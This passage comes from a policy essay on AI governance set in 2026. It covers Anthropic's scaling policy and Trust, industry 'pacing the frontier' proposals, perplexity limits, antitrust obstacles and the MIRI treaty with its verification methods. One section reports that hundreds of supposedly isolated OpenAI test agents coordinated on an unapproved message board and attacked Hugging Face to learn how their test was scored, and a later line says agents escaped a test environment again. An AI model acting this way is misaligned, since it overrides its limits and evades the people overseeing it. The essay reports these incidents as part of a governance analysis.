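- It has clear evidence that it is well ahead. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

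If a competitor merely introduces a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but will not necessarily delay development. Anthropic's policy includes no promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival, where the danger is greatest. The first commitment is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts, which is that the leader of an open race is only as careful as its lead allows. The second is how a sensible player behaves in a trust dilemma, but one careless company is enough to cancel it.

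Anthropic did take on new obligations to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to submit some of these reports to outside reviewers, who can publish their disagreements. This gives critics the information that Olah wanted them to have, but no power to stop a model. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and some that no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. The second conclusion goes too far, because Anthropic has turned down business on principle in its dispute with the Pentagon. But a promise does little to restrain a company that can rewrite it when it becomes expensive to keep.

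### The Trust and the share offering

Anthropic's founders also tried to protect its mission through ownership. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public, Anthropic describes five classes of common stock. Public investors could buy only Class A.

| Class | Holder | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share |
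| N | Mainly strategic business partners | No vote, except where the law requires one |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A vote on certain limited matters |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven founders | 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |

The trustees have no financial stake in the company and must make sure it balances profit against its public purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Before the offering, a large enough majority of investors could abolish the Trust. Fried called this a "kill switch" and thought it made the arrangement workable, since trustees who know that investors can remove them will not go too far. By the same reasoning, they would back down when safety became very expensive. Mowshowitz finds that under the October filing, the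 founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Under these rules, public shareholders who want faster growth cannot outvote the founders or replace most of the board. But they can still put pressure on Anthropic by selling their shares, because a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and pay staff in shares. Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, and it has swung widely since.

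According to Mowshowitz, the filing also shows that the protected founders will not slow frontier development on their own and that their core plan is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. They tell investors that the business will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. In the same filing, the company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Mowshowitz suspects that the company is understating to investors how much it would give up for safety. Even if so, investors who bought shares because of this plan will expect Anthropic to carry it out.

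### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before trading began, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public while quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its interests, and they conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". The signatories include the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Safety researchers signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

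In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety presents the statement it organised as a challenge to the gap between Anthropic's branding and its conduct. *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) lists the Center's three charges: that Anthropic promotes self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropped its commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

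In Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson responded to the company's critics by restating the theory without addressing their charges. The spokesperson said the company had sought "to make safety something on which AI companies compete" and remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

The first two charges are largely right, since Anthropic's own documents support them. But Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy and its reasons on the day it took effect, so the pledges did not change quietly. The third charge is harder to judge, partly because the coalition includes people who want strict rules and people who want hardly any. They can agree that Anthropic's lobbying is selfish without agreeing on what the company should have supported. Some signatories also run AI companies. In the statement, the signatories concede that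 Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but they do not address what would happen if Anthropic alone stopped.

Nate Soares, one of the signatories, deals with that question better in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He considers the usual defence of such companies, that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than others. He isn't sure this could ever justify building something that threatens everyone, but he argues that if it does, the company must also do everything in its power to change the circumstances that force it to race. This is a fair test for the race to the top. A company that accepts the race as given and tells investors it must win has stopped trying to change those circumstances. Anthropic can reply, however, that it has publicly called for the whole industry to slow down.

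### How much ownership rules can protect

Ownership rules determine who decides whether to hold back, but they don't reduce what a company loses by doing so. OpenAI's directors had legal control but lost when staff threatened to leave en masse. Anthropic's leaders dropped the promise to pause while the Trust was in place and before the company had any public shareholders. Investors didn't have to vote anyone down in either case. The pressure came through rivals, who could hire the staff or set the pace of development.

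Anthropic's structure shields seven founders from the market by giving them half the votes on most matters, and outsiders have to trust their judgement. That may help safety if the founders are wise, but it still leaves a few people deciding for everyone else, which is what Pope Leo objects to.

Three companies, including an ice cream maker, are too few to prove that giving guardians the power to overrule investors always fails. The law professor Gadinis (2026) observes that nobody has yet put Anthropic's Trust under real stress. Trustees may also have influenced decisions in private, and nobody can observe how Anthropic would have behaved without them. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same staff during a boom, so guardians might resist pressure better in a calmer market or in a country where researchers have fewer alternative employers. The sample also suffers from a selection effect,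 because a company that stopped building frontier models for safety's sake would no longer appear among the leading laboratories.

Other founders have shown little interest in repeating the experiment. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati left OpenAI to start their own companies, and neither adopted guardians. Elon Musk's xAI was a public benefit corporation for about a year before becoming an ordinary corporation. The founders may have learned from OpenAI's crisis, or investors may prefer companies without such rules.

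The record supports a narrower version of the objection. A company can afford modest caution, and may even profit from a reputation for safety, but it has little reason to give up its place at the frontier while its rivals keep going. Anthropic now says it will accept the strictest limits only if its competitors do too. Getting them all to accept those limits would require a law, or an agreement among competitors of a kind that antitrust authorities usually forbid.

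## Agreements among companies to slow down

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

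The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and its chief science officer Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines. People who disagreed about whether to do so could all sign, because they were asking only for the ability to slow down.

John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. In a trust dilemma, common knowledge can make each developer more confident that the others will hold back. But developers give up little by signing, so a signature can't add much confidence. Schulman also wanted the laboratories to start designing the coordination mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

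### The break-in at Hugging Face

The same month, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Their main aim seems to have been learning how the test was scored rather than stealing the answers.

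In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) stresses that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But he worries that within six to 12 months, a more capable group with the same faults could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

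That timetable is Amodei's personal judgement. The incident is better evidence of how agents behave than of how much harm they could do. It shows that hundreds of agents can work together against their developer's wishes, but they did so in a hacking test, where they had the skills and a reason to use them. Still, leaders will slow down only if they believe a disaster is likely enough, and the break-in persuaded at least one leader that it is.

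### Amodei's three steps

Amodei had earlier called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on, but on 12 September he argued for slowing down. He cited the break-in and recursive self-improvement, which he said had made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had, without a halt to training. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so he expects even an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly. This partly answers the argument that safety researchers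 need a race to give them powerful models to study, since they now have such models and are short of time.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products.
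2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. The other steps depend on it, since a promise to hold back means little if nobody can check it. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but unlike a bank, a company can send its evaluators away by withdrawing their invitation. Companies might also choose lenient evaluators. A policy framework from Anthropic, described by The Decoder, would require an evaluator with no financial ties to the company and set up a rating and assignment system to prevent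 "evaluator shopping".

The second step can slow development only for a limited time. Amodei concedes that Chinese projects will pull ahead if companies in democracies slow down by more than their lead over China. If rivals can match Mythos as soon as Anthropic expects, that lead may be shorter than the year or two he wants. To get that much time, the United States would have to lengthen its lead, for instance by restricting chip exports, or China would have to slow down too.

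### What the other companies endorsed

The heads of three rival companies backed Amodei within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, whose SpaceX now owns xAI under the name SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

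All three endorsed slowing down, but none said how fast development should go. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show they were making "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit themselves.

On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering making the terms binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits may make development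 more careful, but a company can pass them and still train its next model as fast as before.

### How to measure the pace

A limit needs a number that all parties can check. Compute is the obvious candidate because chips can be counted, but companies keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of compute. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less. Legislators have used 10²⁶ operations to define frontier models, so a limit at that level would not have covered most of those Claude models.

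On 22 November Pachocki proposed perplexity instead. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. The model reads a passage in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

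and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A better model has a lower loss. OpenAI measures it on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

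Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 50 per cent, but he doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal that developers promise not to cross a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, since he expects current methods of checking models to get less reliable as the loss falls. Developers would then agree on the next limit.

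Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman generalised the idea on 30 November. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, with safeguards required before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argue that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it is vastly beyond human understanding, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. This goes further than Amodei's plan, which would slow development mainly to finish the work of alignment. But perplexity doesn't compare models with people, so it can't be used alone to judge when a model has exceeded them by too much.

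Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he raised three objections. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details:

- **Loss leaves out reinforcement learning**, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
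- **Companies can manipulate it.** A developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model remains just as capable, at almost no cost.
- **It may push developers in a more dangerous direction.** If only pretraining has a limit, companies will put more into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

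The first objection is the strongest, because it rests on results rather than a guess about how companies would cheat. Pachocki's words "and other measurements" allow for an answer. Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last is closest to what Amodei fears but probably the hardest to measure, because a company would have to estimate how fast its researchers would have worked without AI.

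Companies also can't compare their loss figures yet. Each tests its models on its own code, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. The second model looks much closer to the limit although it is no better. This gives Anthropic a selfish reason to dislike the measure, but Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's own models still holds. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove the distortion, and embedded evaluators could test every company's models on the same secret text.

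Publishing the figures also gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, as Pachocki admits in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He thinks the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing where competitors stand can make a race more dangerous. Embedded evaluators could instead confirm that a company is within a limit without telling its competitors how far it has got.

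### Why the law treats a slowdown with suspicion

Antitrust law exists to make companies compete, and an agreement among AI companies to slow progress resembles an agreement to limit output, whatever its purpose. If steelmakers agree that each will produce less, steel becomes scarce and they can all charge more. American courts usually condemn such a deal without asking whether the companies had a good reason. Companies also compete on quality, and people pay for AI subscriptions partly because they expect the models to get better. If the main suppliers agree to improve their models more slowly, none needs to fear losing customers to a better model, and subscribers get less for the same money.

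A company may lawfully slow down by itself, but the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids companies from agreeing to slow down together. This is a particular problem in a trust dilemma, where each company needs assurance that the others will hold back before it does so. Exchanging those assurances makes restraint rational, but a plaintiff would present the exchange as evidence of an illegal agreement.

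Four paying users filed such a suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in federal court in Northern California on 18 September, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow the improvement of their models, reducing the value of subscriptions. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they built the complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that on 3 October the case was still at the complaint stage and the court had not certified a class, which it must do before the four can represent other subscribers.

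The plaintiffs have to show that there was an agreement and that it harmed them. Praising a competitor's essay is not obviously an agreement, and people can reach the same conclusion independently after an alarming incident. Harm may be even harder to prove, because the companies kept releasing better models. Those releases would be the companies' best evidence against the suit, but they would also be evidence that the companies' pledges had changed little.

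The companies could ask Congress for an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects antitrust experts' opinions for the country's largest business lobby, and almost none of them wanted one. Their main arguments were as follows:

| Position | Argument |
|---|---|
| For an exemption or official guidance | Agreements to slow innovation carry an obvious legal risk whatever the motive, and fear of lawsuits may deter useful cooperation |
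| Against an exemption | Industries have a long history of using safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition |
| For guidance only | Agencies can review a particular plan in advance, and can change guidance more easily than Congress can change a law |
| For regulation instead | Major developers have shown that their own incentives do not keep the public safe |

One expert doubted that courts could weigh safety against competition at all. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from shoddy work. An AI company that defended a slowdown purely on safety grounds might lose in the same way. In their Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse.

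The case for regulation is the most convincing, because an exemption would allow the companies to make an agreement but wouldn't oblige anyone to join or keep it. A law that set the same limit for every developer would bind the reluctant ones too, and competitors wouldn't need to agree on anything. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that even the plaintiffs in *Buist* don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules. In the meantime, an advance review by the Justice Department could protect narrower forms of cooperation, such as common testing methods.

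### What the companies had done by December

By early December the companies had made more progress on letting outsiders see their work than on slowing it:

| Proposal | Progress |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic had begun working with them |
| Audits and board oversight | Six companies had promised them in a voluntary accord |
| Shared measures of progress | OpenAI and Anthropic had published loss curves on different scales |
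| Common limits on capability | Pachocki was still trying to persuade rival laboratories |
| Legal limits on speed | Amodei had outlined principles for a law |

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) lists five elements for such a law. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and give embedded evaluators access. The law would also limit speed, so that AI does not take over its own development completely, and pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

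OpenAI offers the clearest case of actual restraint. In September it paused training and evaluation of its top models, which Altman and Brockman later said came "at a real competitive cost". According to Fortune, it announced a second pause that month after its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. OpenAI did better than the teams in the 43 simulated races, none of which delayed its final system for safety. But it paused in response to its own failures, and when it was far from completing a final system. It did not need outside approval to resume. The Rupture Brief notes that Altman and Brockman's essay also names no outside verifier or government overseer for the limits they propose.

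In November, two months after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's published curves also include three unreleased models from August, September and November. 机器之心 reports that the November model is considerably more capable than Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic was selling.

The pledges may still have been sincere. Amodei never promised to stop training, and without the new safeguards the companies might have moved faster still. His idea of pacing also includes holding a strong model back for more testing. But nobody outside the companies can tell a paced release from an ordinary one until there is an agreed speed to compare it with.

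### Whether the leaders want to freeze their lead

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's point that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But Karpf observes that Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and objects to letting it set the pace for all of them. A leading company has an interest in rules that keep its competitors behind.

Whether a limit on AI development favours the leading company depends on its form. Suppose the leader is at 100 on some scale of ability and its rival is at 90. Under a speed limit of five points a year, the leader stays ten points ahead for as long as the rule lasts. Under a ceiling of 105 until safety improves, the leader soon has to stop and the rival catches up. Amodei has emphasised speed limits and OpenAI has emphasised ceilings, which suits each company's position, though each proposal contains elements of the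 other. Heavy requirements for audits and evaluators would favour all the large companies over new ones.

Self-interest is a weaker explanation for the other endorsements. Musk supported the plan even though his company trails the three leaders and had little to gain from freezing the current ranking. Self-interest also doesn't make a proposal wrong, though it is a good reason to let legislators or independent evaluators set the limits, which Amodei says he wants.

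Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects instead to Anthropic's case for staying ahead. Amodei argues that Anthropic can do more to improve other companies' safety if it leads, but he admits that leading also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is then inducing its rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to improve safety, and that it could encourage safety from second place. Amodei agrees that this would work to some extent, but less powerfully. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and still have influence, and doing so would send its rivals a stronger signal than publishing another essay.

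### Developers outside the pact

Even a perfect agreement among the four companies would leave out the Chinese laboratories and many developers of open-weight models. Berkowitz found no similar change of attitude in China. If the four slow down, the others can catch up, and customers who want a stronger model can switch to them.

McCandlish's disclosure suggests that the outsiders may not need enormous resources. Roughly 29,000 H200s, Nvidia chips that China can already buy under certain conditions, could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at 40 per cent of their rated speed. This covers a single training run but not the experiments before it. An outsider would also need Anthropic's methods to get as much from the same compute, but methods spread through publications, departing employees and theft.

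Open-weight models are even harder to slow down. An evaluator inside a company can delay a release, but once the company publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can train it further. A limit on pretraining alone would leave those developers free to add the reinforcement learning that Kaplan considers more dangerous. Governments could forbid releasing the weights of models above a certain level of ability, but a ban in one country wouldn't stop developers in another from publishing theirs.

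## Agreements between states and how compliance would be checked

Companies can promise to slow down, but only governments can compel a laboratory that refuses, and binding laboratories in both the United States and China requires an agreement between governments. Realists object that a state which holds back becomes vulnerable to one that doesn't. To meet this objection, an agreement must let each side detect cheating in time to respond, so rules for checking compliance take up much of any serious draft.

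*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development when few people had tried to draft such an agreement. One of the most detailed attempts since then is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit known for the view that superintelligence built with present methods would lead to human extinction. The draft has fifteen articles, with numbers, deadlines and penalties. Scher and colleagues call the numbers guesses, but having specific numbers makes it possible to test how such a treaty would work.

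### A treaty against superintelligence

The MIRI draft limits how many operations a developer may use to train a model. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. The rules depend on the size of the training run:

- **Up to 10²² operations,** anyone may train a model without asking. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips need about a week for this.
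- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴,** the developer must report the run in advance and disclose its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must approve it in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an official list.
- **Above 10²⁴,** training is forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

A separate limit of 10²³ operations covers further training of existing models. This addresses Kaplan's worry that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards reinforcement learning. Companies could keep running their old models, including the 50 to 100 that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025.

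The ceiling on training compute is low enough that developers could no longer train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 from scratch. That Chinese model, which was near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

To enforce these limits, governments would track chips. Each state would have 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility. It would submit a register of the chips' locations, types and, where available, serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. It would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips and destroy old ones under supervision. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. A secret supply chain would be hard to build because few companies can make the most advanced chips, and only one, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet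 lithography machines needed to produce them.

The draft would also ban research into better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training over many small sites, and designs for more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and scientists would probably resist this provision most.

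A state accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The treaty's governing council could then order closer monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or bomb the facilities of a country trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that country had signed. The other members would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate attack. A state could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

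The last resort resembles the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed. Inspections make it somewhat safer, because a government that can look inside a building has less reason to attack it on suspicion. But the promise not to retaliate is hard to believe when the target is a nuclear power.

A more basic flaw is that the governing council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. Surprise inspections need the council's approval, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. Either could also block a finding that it was at fault for an unjustified attack. Scher and colleagues defend this structure on the grounds that it reflects who holds power in AI, and they expect each country to rely on its own intelligence services as well. That may be realistic, but the inspections would be weakest for the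 two countries most able to build superintelligence.

Each government could also object that the treaty would benefit the other more. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the draft treaty's drawbacks, though American companies could keep using the stronger models they already had. The United States might accept the treaty anyway if it believed its lead was short. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that Chinese companies would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

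### Lighter agreements

Many people support a ban without agreeing on how to enforce it. In October 2025, tens of thousands signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. The statement has the same aim as MIRI's draft but names no limits, inspectors or penalties. Some signatories might well object to specific enforcement terms, such as having a Chinese official approve training runs in Texas.

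A month earlier, more than 200 prominent people had issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that no AI should do or be used for, such as controlling nuclear weapons or copying itself without human permission. Red lines keep particular uses out of competition. Governments can accept them more easily because they place little burden on companies, but they don't limit how fast a laboratory can train its next model.

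*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends that any developer exceeding a compute threshold be required to pass audits of its models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause the work if it found the risks unacceptable. Development would otherwise continue, whereas MIRI's draft would stop it by default. Less would be lost if the danger turned out to be small, but the institutes would need to recognise a dangerous model in time and be willing to stop a powerful company.

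An even less demanding agreement would only require states to agree in advance on warning signs, such as a model copying itself to outside servers, and to each prepare a way to halt training if one appeared. Rivals could sign it while still racing to develop AI, because it would barely restrict them until a warning sign appeared.

Scher and colleagues have a good objection to waiting for a warning. If nobody can predict when a dangerous ability will emerge, the first sign of it may come from a model that is already trained. Governments would then have to control how people use that model, which is harder than preventing its training. The break-in at Hugging Face is also discouraging, because the companies kept releasing stronger models even after such a clear warning. An agreement made beforehand might have led them to do more, since they would not have had to negotiate a response afterward.

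### How a compute limit wears out

A fixed limit on compute gets weaker every year, because researchers learn to train equally good models with fewer operations. If the number of operations needed falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a cap of C operations allows what would have taken

C × gᵗ

operations when the cap began. Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3, which comes from a 2024 study. At that rate, a cap of 10²⁶ operations allows after three years what would take 2.7 × 10²⁷ today.

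The current rate may be higher. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations, which suggests rapid progress but doesn't provide a yearly figure. If the yearly factor were 6 instead of 3, the same cap would allow the equivalent of 2.2 × 10²⁸ operations after three years, eight times as much.

Training DeepSeek-V3 took three times as many operations as MIRI's draft treaty permits. If the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, developers could legally match DeepSeek-V3 after one year. A treaty signed in August 2025 with no limits on research would therefore have allowed new models at that level by August 2026.

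The treaty's technical staff could keep lowering the ceiling, but they would also have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. If the operations needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, after three years 0.6 of an H100 could do what 16 did at the start. Inspectors would then have to track single machines, and eventually ordinary home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about 7, roughly two years' progress at the usual rate.

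This is why the draft restricts research. If the restrictions reduced the yearly factor from 3 to 1.2, the cap would weaken as much in 18 years as it otherwise would in three. A treaty that limited compute but not research would mostly gain a few years. That might still be worthwhile, since Amodei thinks even one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk.

Stopping human researchers may no longer be enough. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they judged that the models then available were not obviously capable of advancing AI research much by themselves. Amodei says this has since changed. If existing models can find better training methods, inspectors would need to know what people ask those models to do, as well as which new ones they train. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would require much more intrusive controls, which their draft does not include.

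### Checking what a state declares

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that the computing a state declares follows the rules, and that the state isn't doing any other computing in secret. For the first task, they need to confirm that a model came from the code and data its developer reported, then test whether the model meets the agreed standards.

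Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at RAND, drew on existing research and 18 interviews with experts. They describe six largely independent ways to check:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Each chip records traces of its work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and states may distrust the chips' supplier |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
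| Physical sensors | Power meters show how hard the chips are working, and inspectors rerun parts of the declared work | Developers may design code or data to fool the rerun |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations with protection and rewards | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie |
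| Intelligence work | Each state spies on the other | Third parties cannot easily confirm the findings |

A data centre with 10,000 H100s could perform about 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. If power readings show that the chips were busy throughout and the operator declares only 6 × 10²⁵ operations, inspectors know that 2.5 × 10²⁵ are unaccounted for, enough for 25 training runs at MIRI's ceiling.

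But one such run would use only 1.2 per cent of the total, so inspectors whose estimate was off by 2 per cent could miss it. Power readings are therefore more useful for detecting large violations than for enforcing a ceiling as low as MIRI's.

A simpler method is to make forbidden training physically difficult. With current techniques, training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does. If inspectors connect the chips with slow cables, the owner can still sell access to an existing model but can't easily train a new one. This would stop working if researchers learned to train large models over slow connections, which is one reason the draft bans research on how to do so.

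*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also considers limits on these connections promising, but describes verification research as nascent. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually be confident in all six methods, and find plausible answers to every technical problem they identified. For now, they think a determined state could probably get around the three technical methods, while the other three could provide some assurance with little preparation.

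A 2024 study that Scher and colleagues cite estimated that it would take two to five years to develop chips secure enough to report on their own use, though weaker versions might be ready within months. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. Inspectors would therefore have to stay in the data centres at first, and owners would have to switch off chips whose use the inspectors couldn't check.

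Inspectors can also confirm that a state obeyed a rule without knowing whether the rule made anyone safer. Baker and colleagues stress that proving a developer stayed below a limit on operations does not show that the limit was low enough.

### Finding what a state hides

A state would need a secret data centre to cheat on a large scale. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and that intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about a site with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The table shows how long a secret site would take to complete training runs of different sizes, at the same speed as before.

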